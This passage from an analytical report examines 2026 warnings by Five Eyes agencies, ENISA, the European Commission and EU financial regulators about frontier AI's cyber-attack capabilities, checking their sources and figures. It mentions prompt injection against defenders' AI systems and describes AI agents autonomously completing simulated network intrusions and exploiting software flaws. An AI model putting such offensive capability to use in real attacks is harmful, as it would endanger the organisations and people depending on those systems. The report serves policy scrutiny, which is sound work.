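The NCSC, which signed for the UK, is more careful elsewhere. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, says AI is "highly likely" to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups, which means a probability of about 80% to 90% on the yardstick. The joint statement is probably less careful because it is a call to action for executives and because six agencies had to agree on every sentence.

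The agencies may well know more than they published. They can intercept attackers' messages, and victims tell them about incidents in confidence. The UK's NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, and few of the details are public. Agencies can also test models themselves. In a release accompanying the statement, *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), New Zealand's NCSC said it was using frontier models and working with their providers.

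The agencies have good reasons for keeping such evidence secret. If an agency revealed that a group had used AI to write a particular exploit, the group might realise that someone was reading its messages and change how it communicates. Publishing details of an unfixed flaw would help other attackers.

Outsiders can't judge how good the agencies' evidence is because it is secret. The agencies may have intercepted plans for attacks, tested unreleased models, or mainly read Anthropic's announcement, and each would justify a different degree of alarm. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* noted that the agencies didn't claim to rely on classified sources. The six signatures also aren't six independent confirmations, because the agencies share information and may all be relying on the same tests.

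The agencies could have given readers more to check without exposing a source. A dated forecast with a probability would have let readers judge later whether it was right. They could also have published the number of incidents in which they had confirmed that attackers used AI.

### How news reports changed the claim

The same AFP story appeared under two different headlines. The Straits Times wrote that AI "can outpace cybersecurity norms" in months, which is fairly close to the warning's sentence about outdated assumptions. CBS News chose *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. The Five Eyes agencies never wrote that AI would bypass defences. They advised installing updates and checking identities, which there would be little point in doing if AI could soon get past both.

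CyberScoop reported that dangerous models were "months away" from being publicly available, as did Stanciuc (2026) in *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*. The Five Eyes statement contains no prediction about when any model will be released. The reported timing was also out of date, because Fable 5 had already been on public sale for a few days before the US order.

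Other outlets made the warning more dramatic or put the threat further away than the agencies had:

- Regan, in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months*, a CNN report, wrote that models able to launch attacks that could overwhelm defences were months away.
- Gizmodo's headline was *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent*. The agencies did write that breaches "will occur", but added that preparation can keep them from becoming major crises.
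- Computer Weekly published *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), although the agencies wrote that attackers were already using AI.
- NDTV attributed the statement to a council of intelligence oversight bodies, which hadn't signed it.

The warning's text best supports the summary in Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, that frontier AI will fundamentally transform both offensive and defensive capabilities within months. Most headlines about the warning left out the effect on defence.

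### Support and criticism

John Strand, who owns a security firm and spent 15 years in the Five Eyes intelligence community, told ClearanceJobs that AI was already speeding up every stage of an attack and that governments were badly behind in understanding this. Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs called the warning "fear-mongering". He argued that an AI agent carries out the same attacks as existing tools, and that attackers succeed because organisations have underinvested in security for years.

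Swift agrees with the agencies that agents can already run an attack, and recommends much the same measures. They disagree about whether doing familiar things faster changes the risk. If attackers who once needed six weeks to write an exploit now need a day, the risk rises for a company that takes a month to install an update, but changes little for one that has left the same flaw open for three years.

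Kristen Santora of Invi Grid, a technology company, objected that organisations should worry about the AI systems they already run as well as attackers who use AI. In the statement, the agencies recommend connecting AI to security operations but don't explain how to protect it from prompt injection or other tampering.

Olivia Shen, who studies technology and security at the University of Sydney, supported the warning but told CNN that small and medium-sized businesses would be "like sitting ducks". The statement offers these businesses little. For example, its advice to give security chiefs more authority doesn't help businesses without a security chief.

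Some supporters also used the warning to make their own points. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chairs the US House Homeland Security Committee, told CyberScoop that it underscored how close China was to matching American AI, although the agencies don't mention China.

### Whether events fit the timescale

The forecast about AI's capabilities has held up well. By December two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network, and the UK agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Access also widened in October, when Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.1 to security professionals who passed its checks. CyberScoop estimates that open-weight models trail the leading ones by six to eight months, which would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview between October and December 2026.

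There is also good evidence that cyberdefence is changing. In November Horne said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. A British government trial of frontier AI on its own networks found hundreds of potential problems, some of them critical.

As in September, experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). More than four months after the joint statement, Horne still expected an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months". If that period restarts each time someone repeats the forecast, the forecast can never be proved wrong.

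Horne had given a longer timescale for actual attacks before he signed the statement. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026), published five days earlier, quotes his forecast that hackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. The two forecasts are compatible if the statement's "months" refers to what models can do and 2028 to when attackers use them widely. The article's headline doesn't match RUSI's account of the same lecture, which gives a full year for the 200 incidents and links only about three-quarters of them to states.

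In November the NCSC forecast that attackers were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. People will be able to check this forecast, but its deadline is somewhat unclear. "By 2028" could mean before that year begins, while the headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives "within two years", which runs to November 2028. Investigators would also have to establish that the malware used AI.

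## The EU's July 2026 advice on frontier AI and cybersecurity

On 7 July 2026, two weeks after the Five Eyes warning, ENISA published *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*. ENISA explains how AI could help attackers in much more detail than the Five Eyes agencies did, and it cites sources. Its explanations are mostly more reliable than its numbers. ENISA presents a figure for the fastest quarter of intrusions as the median for all of them, and its forecast for open-weight models isn't in the source it cites. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published the same day, claims that attackers have a structural advantage but gives no source.

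### How ENISA agreed the text

ENISA finished an internal draft of the paper on 4 May, about four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. On 8 May it sent a version to the CSIRTs Network, which links national incident response teams, and to EU-CyCLONe, which links the national authorities that manage large cyber crises. ENISA worked their comments into versions dated 29 May and 11 June. Its Management Board, where every member state has a seat, then discussed the paper before the final edits on 18 and 19 June.

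The officials who would have to act on the advice therefore had about six weeks to object to it. This makes the recommendations more likely to be workable, but it does not verify the numbers. Nearly all the web sources in the footnotes were accessed on 18 June, so someone apparently opened the links just before the text was final. This is an improvement on the Threat Landscape 2025, which contains dead links.

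The text is also inconsistent in two places. ENISA announces seven structural challenges but lists eight, one of which is really an opportunity to write safer software. It also calls old systems an "existential risk" in a heading, but writes in the paragraph below that AI doesn't automatically make them impossible to defend. Late comments may explain both inconsistencies, but the version history doesn't show who changed what.

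ENISA acknowledges that AI can improve security but chose to focus the paper on the challenges, so it is a poor source on whether AI favours attackers or defenders. ENISA describes the recommendations on the publication page as an initial set that it plans to refine.

### Why repair becomes the bottleneck

ENISA's main argument is that AI reduces the effort of finding flaws more than the effort of dealing with them. Suppose a company that makes heating controls for large buildings receives 10 reports of possible flaws a week, and its engineers can handle 12. For each report, they have to confirm that the flaw exists, judge how serious it is, write a patch and test it. If AI raises reports to 40 a week, the backlog grows by 28 every week. AI can also write patches, but somebody has to check that they don't introduce new flaws.

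The engineers can't ignore reports of minor flaws, because an attacker may be able to combine several into a working attack. ENISA therefore advises organisations to put less effort into finding flaws and more into deciding which to fix first. It recommends the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a given flaw, and the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange, which lets manufacturers state whether a flaw in a component affects their product.

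Publishing a patch also helps attackers locate the flaw it fixes, so organisations need to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. In April, CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* estimated that AI systems find flaws in minutes to hours and attackers turn them into attacks within days, while large organisations typically take 30 to 60 days to install patches.

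Part of that delay arises because many organisations require a committee to approve changes to important systems. ENISA thinks such committees are too slow for automated attacks, and suggests that providers of critical services may be forced to let software install patches without human approval. The providers would have to weigh the risk that a patch breaks something against what ENISA calls the "near-certainty" of an AI-driven breach.

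"Near-certainty" is too strong for most patches. ZeroDayClock's *Independent Reproducibility Guide* estimates that roughly 1.5% of published flaws have confirmed exploitation. At that rate, a hospital that automatically installed patches for 1,000 flaws would take 1,000 small risks of an outage to close about 15 flaws that attackers are known to have used anywhere. Automatic patching is easier to justify for machines that outsiders can reach than for devices such as ventilators.

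CERT-EU disagrees with ENISA on this point, or at least has a different emphasis. It argues that organisations can't safely skip testing, staged installation or plans for undoing a patch. Until a patch is installed, they can use temporary protections, such as a firewall rule that blocks the attack. ENISA wants people to keep reviewing AI's decisions during an incident and wants security teams to detect and respond to attacks in under ten minutes, but it doesn't explain how they could do both.

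Small firms, which are short of money and specialists, suffer most from this and may be unable to afford the best models. Old systems are a problem because AI makes their software easier to analyse, while few people still understand it and its maker may no longer issue patches. ENISA recommends isolating such systems, monitoring them and replacing them in stages. It expects some small organisations to move to cloud services instead.

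Better patching doesn't help against every attack. ENISA warns that attackers increasingly hide malicious code in updates or components that victims trust. An organisation that installs every update immediately would also install the malicious ones. ENISA doesn't discuss this disadvantage of automatic patching.

### Vulnerability reports written by AI

Open-source projects experienced the bottleneck first. Many of them depend on a few maintainers, and some pay rewards, called bug bounties, to people who report flaws. By early 2026, people were using AI to produce large numbers of reports. Many were repetitive, superficial or wrong, and maintainers had to read them all to find the real flaws.

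The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. ENISA writes that curl shut down its vulnerability disclosure programme, which would mean nobody could report flaws in the normal way. CERT-EU correctly says that the bounty ended. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was still working through reports later in the year, as his blog, daniel.haxx.se, shows.

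HackerOne, which manages such programmes, also paused new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty. That programme had paid researchers more than $1.5 million since 2012, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. About 80% of payouts were for finding flaws and 20% for helping to fix them. HackerOne said AI had changed the balance between what researchers find and what open-source projects can fix, so bad reports were only part of the problem.

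Companies told ENISA that the quality of AI-written reports had since risen considerably. This is good for security but doesn't reduce the maintainers' work. They can reject a bad report, but a good one requires them to write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, and publish an explanation. Stenberg described spending almost whole days on this and working longer hours than ever.

### Checking the numbers

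ENISA uses six quantitative claims to show how urgent the problem is. They rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| ENISA's claim | Basis | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can weaponise a flaw within 15 minutes of disclosure | Probably a 2022 finding about scanning | Measurement of something else |
| The median time from break-in to data theft is 72 minutes | The fastest quarter of one company's cases | Measurement, misdescribed |
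| Attackers are likely to have exploits before fixes exist | One security company's figure, taken from another's blog | Vendor's estimate |
| The time from discovery to weaponisation is approaching zero | A website that combines lists of exploited flaws | Measurement with a strong bias |
| Open-weight models may catch up in 9 to 12 months | A post that contains no such forecast | Forecast with no stated basis |
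| One firm's flaws rose to about 500 a day | A conversation with an unnamed firm | Anecdote |

ENISA cites the Australian edition of a news article for both the 15-minute and the 72-minute figures. The British edition, SecurityBrief UK's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes* (2026), has no 15-minute figure. That figure probably comes from a 2022 report by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Computing's *15 minutes* quotes the report as saying that attackers "typically start scanning for vulnerabilities within 15 minutes" of an announcement. Scanning means looking for machines that run the affected software. Breaking into them also requires an exploit, which may take days to write.

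Attackers were also scanning quickly before today's AI models existed. *Attackers Took 5 Minutes to Start Scanning for Exchange Server Flaws* (Sheridan, 2021) reported that criminals were looking for vulnerable Microsoft email servers five minutes after Microsoft disclosed the flaws in March 2021. The Palo Alto Networks report for 2026 also describes scanning within minutes, according to Expert Insights' *90% of Breaches Linked to Preventable Gaps, Unit 42 Finds*. These reports do not show that AI has made attackers faster.

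The 72-minute figure, which the Paris Peace Forum also used, comes from more than 750 incidents that Palo Alto Networks investigated for its clients. The company's summary, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), attributes it to "the fastest cases". The press release in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* says more specifically that the fastest 25% of intrusions reached data theft in 72 minutes, down from 285 a year earlier. This could mean that a quarter of intrusions took 72 minutes or less, or that 72 minutes was typical within that quarter. Either way, at least three-quarters took longer, so 72 minutes can't be the median for all intrusions.

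The incidents took place between October 2024 and September 2025, before the models that prompted ENISA's paper existed. ENISA uses the figure in its chapter on vulnerabilities and patches, but attackers got in through a software flaw in only 22% of the cases and through deception or stolen login details in 65%. *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) gives a still shorter time of 25 minutes, which comes from simulated attacks.

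Some of ENISA's advice also resembles that of Palo Alto Networks. ENISA wants governments to cut ineffective security tools and add AI platforms that combine data from many systems. Palo Alto Networks tells customers to simplify and move to a unified platform, which the company sells. The advice may still be good, but it needs support from a source that doesn't profit from it.

ENISA's source on negative time to exploit is a Suzu Labs blog post, *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026). The post relays an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, that the mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days. CERT-EU had cited Mandiant's report by name in April, so ENISA had a better source available. ENISA's wording is cautious, however. It reports a "likelihood" that attackers will have exploits before fixes are available,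 and attributes the concern to the organisations it consulted.

CERT-EU goes further and concludes that exploitation "typically occurs before a patch exists". A negative mean doesn't show that. If attackers exploited nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, even though most of the attacks came after the patch. The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploits.

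Mandiant's figure fell below zero in 2024, so the decline began well before Mythos. A negative figure also limits how much faster patching can help, because nobody can install a patch that doesn't exist yet. Suzu Labs concludes that organisations should spend more on finding intruders who are already inside their networks. ENISA recommends both this and faster patching.

ENISA cites the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. ENISA describes this as the time from discovery, but the discovery date is usually unknown. The median fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 days for 2021 and zero for 2025, according to the website's method page. Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* repeated a projection that the time was heading towards one minute.

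Much of this fall could appear even if attackers never got faster. Suppose attackers always exploit half of the flaws in the dataset on the day of disclosure and the other half exactly two years later. The average delay for flaws from 2018 would be one year. For flaws from early 2026, only the same-day attacks could have happened by May 2026, so the average would be zero. ZeroDayClock's 2026 group contains just 44 flaws and can't yet include any exploited long after disclosure.

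The older delays are also too long in some cases. ZeroDayClock uses the date a flaw joined a list of exploited vulnerabilities, and the US government's list only started in November 2021. A flaw from 2018 that attackers used immediately could therefore appear to have a delay of more than three years. The site reduces this problem by taking some earlier dates from a database of exploits. An "independent agent" audited the figures in May 2026, but it checked only whether they followed from the method.

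Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, found further problems. The site defined its measure once as the time until an attack and once as the time until an exploit was available. It counted 320 flaws from 2024 that attackers had used before disclosure, while VulnDB, a commercial database that Jericho works on, had 89. Jericho has an interest in promoting VulnDB, but the difference is too large to accept the trend as reported. Jericho does think AI could greatly speed up the writing of complex exploits.

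ENISA writes that open-weight models "may reach a similar level of capability" to frontier models in 9 to 12 months, and that existing models can already produce comparable results when experts use them. It cites Fort's post *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* for both claims, but the post contains no forecast of 9 to 12 months or any other period.

The post offers some support for the claim about experts. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells AI for finding and repairing flaws. AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had publicised, isolated the relevant code and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight detected a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one model worked out the complete chain of errors.

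Searching a whole program is a different task, because the model must first find the relevant code. Fort acknowledges this, and also acknowledges that the models sometimes got hints and had no tools for running code. The models also often reported flaws that had already been fixed. When AISLE showed them the repaired FreeBSD code, only one of the models tested correctly labelled it safe in all three attempts, and three labelled it vulnerable every time. Sent as bug reports, those wrong answers would have wasted a lot of a maintainer's time.

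The forecast is hard to check because ENISA doesn't define "similar level" or give a start date. The period ends between January and April 2027 if counted from Anthropic's announcement, or between April and July 2027 if counted from ENISA's paper. CERT-EU had written in April 2026 that the gap was narrowing, but gave no figure in months.

A company told ENISA that its number of CVEs had risen from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the first quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day after it started using frontier AI tools. A CVE is an entry in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities. ENISA doesn't name the company or say how many days the higher rate lasted.

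The figure of 500 a day for one company can't refer to published CVEs, because that would be almost three times the worldwide total. Certitude, a consultancy, counted about 184 a day worldwide between January and April 2026. A mid-year forecast in APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) put the year's total at roughly 66,000, or about 180 a day. The 500 were probably unconfirmed findings from a first search of old code, which would produce many results at first and fewer later.

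The anecdote is still a believable account of how much AI can add to an engineering team's workload. It also shows a benefit, because the defender found flaws in its own products, presumably before attackers did.

ENISA devotes much of the rest of its advice to quotations from CERT-EU and from Dutch, Irish and Belgian agencies. These are expert judgements, and they are not independent of each other. The Dutch advice, for instance, responded to Anthropic's announcement, as Techzine's *Dutch government warns against controversial Anthropic Mythos model* reports.

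### CERT-EU's own experiment

CERT-EU's April post gives more weight to defence than ENISA's paper does, and describes a test by CERT-EU's staff. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, they built a system of AI agents from publicly available models. Some agents searched a program's code for flaws, while others tried to exploit them. The agents shared what they learned, and the system could then write a patch and submit it for review.

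The system "consistently" found exploitable flaws in the kind of software organisations use every day, and CERT-EU reported them to the maintainers. This supports ENISA's claim about experts with existing models better than Fort's post does, because CERT-EU has no product to sell and tested the whole process. CERT-EU doesn't say how many programs it tested, how many flaws the system found or how often the system was wrong, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked.

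CERT-EU judges that attackers currently have an advantage, because only defenders have to check every finding and repair each flaw correctly. In the long term, it expects software to become safer, provided developers don't add new flaws as fast as they remove old ones. Companies left many flaws undiscovered for decades because searching was expensive, and each one repaired now is gone for good.

The post also cites the criminal group FunkSec as evidence that AI helps attackers with little skill. FunkSec was briefly the world's most prolific ransomware group, and the security company Check Point concluded that AI had generated much of the group's software. The case is suggestive, but a group's skill is hard to judge from outside, and the number of victims it announces is a poor measure of damage.

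CERT-EU's numbers need checking too. CERT-EU writes that the finalists in DARPA's contest found 54 flaws "in just four hours", but their systems ran for about 143 hours.

### What the Commission claims

The Commission's Action Plan starts with the benefits. It expects AI to let security teams work faster and on a larger scale, and urges organisations to start using the models that are already available. It also warns that AI lowers the skill, time and money that attackers need. Its main claims have uneven support:

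| Claim | Source in the plan |
|---|---|
| AI is already "a defining element of the threat landscape" | ENISA's Threat Landscape 2025 |
| AI models can complete longer and longer cybersecurity tasks | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Available AI can already strengthen the EU's defences | CERT-EU's April post |
| Criminals will increasingly get access to frontier capabilities | None |
| AI finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, which favours attackers | None |

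The European Commission repeats the phrase "a defining element" from the Threat Landscape 2025 as an established fact, although the phrase was already too strong there. It describes the UK results more carefully, as recent research from controlled tests. But it attaches them to a sentence about how AI will help defenders, even though the UK institute's cyber ranges test attacks.

The claim about repair matters most because the Commission uses it to justify a new programme. The Commission writes that the difference in speed creates a "structural imbalance to the advantage of the attackers". The nearest footnotes lead to a public letter on Google Docs whose signatories asked for such a programme.

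The first half of the claim is plausible. HackerOne and the curl maintainers had more findings than they could handle, and the AI systems in DARPA's contest found more flaws than they repaired. But a backlog helps attackers only if they can find the same flaws or learn about them. A company whose AI finds 1,000 flaws and whose engineers repair 300 is safer than before if attackers would have found the flaws anyway, but it is in serious danger if its list of the other 700 leaks.

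The Commission's plan, ENISA's July paper and CERT-EU's post share sources, so they aren't three separate EU findings. ENISA quotes CERT-EU, and the Commission cites both agencies, though not ENISA's July paper. Much of the alarm in all three goes back to Anthropic's announcement and reports by security companies. ENISA promises to align its recommendations with the Commission's plan.

### Measures that would produce evidence

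Most of the leading organisations that test AI models before release are outside the EU, so the Commission wants to fund an evaluation capacity inside the EU in 2027 to provide some evidence of its own. The staff would test what models can do, in cybersecurity and other areas, and whether developers' safeguards work. On 2 August 2026, the Commission also gained powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information about the most capable models and access to them for evaluation.

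ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are due to set up a secure testing platform by the end of 2026. Hospitals, power companies and public authorities could use it to try AI on simulated copies of their systems, for instance to find flaws or respond to an attack. This could supply evidence about how AI affects defence, but participants would bring their own tools and remain responsible for their own methods. If one hospital tests a model on ten old servers and another tests it on a modern network, ENISA can't learn much by averaging their results. It would need at least some tasks that every participant does in the same way, with and without AI.

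The programme on repair, which the Commission calls a Grand Challenge, is also due to start by the end of 2026. Companies, researchers and open-source developers would build an AI system that helps security teams through the whole process of fixing a flaw, and test it under realistic conditions. If the organisers record how long each repair takes and how many patches fail, they could learn whether the imbalance the Commission describes is real and whether it is shrinking.

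Evidence about attackers gets less attention. The Commission asks ENISA to "explore ways" of getting AI companies to share more threat intelligence, and ENISA's paper recommends that national authorities publish anonymised data from simulations of frontier AI. None of the plan's nine key actions would require investigators to record whether an attacker used AI.

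## Financial authorities on AI and systemic cyber risk

On 7 July 2026, the day ENISA and the European Commission published their advice, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warned that frontier AI models threaten the stability of the EU's financial system. The ESRB, which monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, had raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" to "severe" in late June. It expects attackers to gain more than defenders at first, and defences to improve later. The ESRB does not estimate the probability of a crisis or the losses from AI-driven attacks. It bases its warning on how much damage an attack could do and how little time banks would have to react.

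### What a formal warning is

The EU created the ESRB in 2010, after the financial crisis. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), chairs its General Board, which includes the heads of central banks and financial supervisors. Sweden, for example, has both its central bank and its financial supervisor on the Board, according to Sveriges Riksbank's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system* (2026).

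The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can't order a bank to do anything, but it can issue a warning when it sees a significant risk, or a recommendation when it wants someone to take a particular step. Only a recommendation obliges its recipients to act or explain why they haven't. In *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), the ESRB asks authorities to take the risk into account when they supervise banks, and to make sure that banks' directors are committed to dealing with it.

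The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, told them to assess the cyber threat from AI without delay and to draw up an action plan by 31 October 2026. The EU's authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets said that they "concur" with the European Systemic Risk Board's (ESRB) warning, according to European Pensions' *ESAs urge financial entities to adapt cybersecurity capabilities following ESRB AI warning*. Neither response adds much evidence for the warning, because Christine Lagarde leads both the ECB and the ESRB, and the heads of the other three authorities sit on the ESRB's General Board.

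### From "elevated" to "severe"

The ESRB rates risks over the next three years as "systemic risk", "elevated systemic risk" or "severe systemic risk". The key to its risk chart doesn't give a probability or an amount of damage for any level. "Severe" is the highest level, so the rating can't go up again if AI models improve.

In March, the ESRB's General Board wrote in *Outcomes of the 61st General Board meeting* (2026) that the risk of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure "remains elevated due to heightened geopolitical tensions". The Board didn't mention AI. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

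By the June meeting, governments had announced a memorandum to end the war in the Middle East, and the Board judged that economic and financial risks had eased. But it wrote in the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026) that cyber risk "has become severe". The tensions it had cited in March are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. The Board pointed to frontier AI models and called their capabilities "a structural increase in systemic cyber risk".

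The evidence is in a supporting paper, the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), which covers data up to 1 June. Its main measurement comes from AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. The newest models could complete every step, while models from the end of 2025 had completed 34% of the steps on average.

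This is a large improvement in a few months, but AISI's ranges have usually had no defenders, whereas a large bank has a security team on duty around the clock. The ESRB acknowledges "limited data on the real-world application" of these models. It raised the rating because models did better in tests and AI companies reported new discoveries, and it cites no rise in successful attacks on banks.

The paper and the formal warning differ in how firmly they state the main claims:

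| Subject | Supporting paper | Formal warning |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Models "are reported to be highly capable" | Models "are highly capable" |
| Human involvement | The entire attack chain is not necessarily "fully autonomous" | Models can attack by "autonomously executing full-scale cyber-attacks" |
| Balance in the near term | A "decisive" advantage for attackers | Gains in attack are "likely to outweigh the benefits" |

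The warning makes firmer claims than the paper about what models can do, but more cautious ones about whether attackers or defenders gain more. Its caution is better supported than the paper's position, because neither document includes a measurement comparing the two sides' gains.

### How an attack on one bank could become a crisis

Most cyber incidents in finance have harmed one institution and left the rest of the system working. According to the ESRB, this stability depends on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping, and on complex, coordinated attacks being expensive. AI could weaken all of these conditions by making attacks cheaper and leaving less time to install patches.

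Shared technology makes simultaneous failures likely. Banks often run the same software, rent computers from the same cloud companies and use the same open-source components, so one flaw can expose many of them.

Suppose 20 banks each have a 5% chance of a serious outage in a given year, so that on average one bank a year has an outage. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that five or more banks have outages in the same year is about 0.3%. If the only possible cause is a flaw in software that all 20 use, there is a 5% chance that they all have outages together. A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would miss this difference, because each bank's risk is the same in both cases.

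EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports ECB evidence that about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks began with an outside provider. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks to keep a register of their technology suppliers. But the ESRB notes that the register may miss a supplier's own suppliers, and that some institutions don't have to keep one.

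The damage would be worst at the companies that process payments and settle trades, because banks can't easily replace them. If a payment system stopped for two days, employers couldn't pay wages, and even banks with plenty of money couldn't send it to each other.

The effects of an attack can also spread through fear. Finextra's *ESRB warns cyber threats pose systemic risk* describes an earlier report in which the ESRB argued that an incident can become a systemic crisis if it destroys, encrypts or alters data such as account balances, and people lose trust in the financial system as a result. Customers who can't tell whether their savings still exist may also withdraw money from banks that were not attacked, which could leave those banks short of cash.

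The ESRB illustrates these mechanisms with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of trust in smaller institutions | Criminals, some with links to states | Some crypto companies fail, authorities have to take over one bank, and customers move money to larger banks |
| Long-term spying | Intelligence services | Banks keep working but lose confidential information and, over time, business to foreign rivals |
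| Disruption of core infrastructure | A state that obtains a frontier model | Payment and settlement systems fail during a disinformation campaign, and the attackers leak the model to criminals |

The ESRB says it attaches no likelihood to any of its scenarios. Their outcomes also depend on its assumptions about defence. The disruption scenario, for example, assumes that backup arrangements can't absorb the attack, but the ESRB didn't test any real ones. The scenarios are useful for rehearsing a crisis, but they aren't evidence that one is likely.

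In all three, EU institutions lack approved access to frontier models or haven't obtained it, which supports the ESRB's request for such access. Access was a real problem when the ESRB wrote the paper. Anthropic had suspended its latest models after the US order, and the ESRB counted only one prominent developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral.

### Why attackers may gain first

The ESRB expects the defensive benefits of frontier AI to appear gradually "over the next few years". Until then, it expects higher risk in the "short to medium term". It doesn't say how long that term lasts, so it is unclear when the forecast should have come true.

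Like other organisations, banks have to test patches, wait for suppliers and keep old systems running, which limits how quickly they can benefit from AI. Smaller banks are at a further disadvantage because tools and specialist staff cost them nearly as much as they cost large banks.

The ESRB concedes that the rules banks must follow also slow them down. Financial authorities could therefore shorten the dangerous period, for instance by agreeing in advance which emergency patches may skip some of the usual approvals.

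The argument is weakest on attackers' access to the models. The ESRB thinks attackers will probably "eventually" obtain comparable ones through leaks, theft, independent development or open release. If that takes two years and banks get the models now, banks could benefit first. The ESRB's forecast is more convincing if attackers get access soon, or if European banks also have to wait. Older models may also already be good enough for many attacks, as CERT-EU's experiment suggests.

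The ESRB expects AI to help defence more than attack in the longer run, "as has been the case with previous technological shifts". It doesn't name these shifts, though Anthropic's researchers had made a similar argument about fuzzing.

### The Financial Stability Board, the UK and the ECB

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities for the G20. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned the G20's finance ministers that AI changes the speed, scale and cost of cyberattacks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* that Bailey ranked the threat above every other concern about financial stability. This ranking helps ministers decide what to discuss first, but it doesn't measure how likely a crisis is, and a risk can move to the top because the others have shrunk.

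In May, the Bank of England had issued a joint warning with the UK's Treasury and Financial Conduct Authority. The three institutions judged that current models' cyber skills may exceed those of skilled practitioners in some areas, according to Digital Watch's *UK financial regulators highlight operational risks linked to frontier AI*. This is another judgement about capability. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the Bank and the FSB are less independent of each other than their separate statements suggest.

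The ECB returned to the subject in November with an article by Wendelborn (2026), in *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*. EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026) summarises the ECB's reasons as cheaper and faster attacks, higher costs for defenders, unequal access to advanced models and dependence on outside providers. These closely match the ESRB's. If EconoTimes kept the ECB's wording, the ECB made a weaker claim, using "could" where the ESRB used "likely".

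Lagarde was more forceful in public, calling AI-amplified cyber threats the biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The same month, the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) opened its overview with the dangers from high AI company valuations, government finances and geopolitical tensions. Its foreword mentions cyber threats among several risks. The two positions could be consistent if Lagarde meant the danger that could strike fastest and the review described the outlook for the whole economy.

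### No losses tied to AI

Neither the ESRB's warning nor its supporting paper gives a figure for any bank's losses from an AI-driven attack. The paper's only loss figure is an estimate that the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 cost US Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. A faulty security software update caused that outage, not an attack, and many of the companies weren't in finance.

The ECB's figures show where incidents began and whether they were malicious, but not what they cost or whether AI was involved. Bailey's ranking doesn't measure losses either.

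Financial authorities are in a better position than most to collect this information. DORA requires financial firms to report major technology incidents, and their final reports include costs. GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks* mentions that the EU authorities published their first annual report on these incidents in 2026. If firms also had to record any evidence that attackers used AI, supervisors could at least compare the cost of attacks with and without such evidence. Investigators would still miss many cases, for the same reasons that AI is hard to recognise in CERT-EU's records.

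### Acting without proof of uplift

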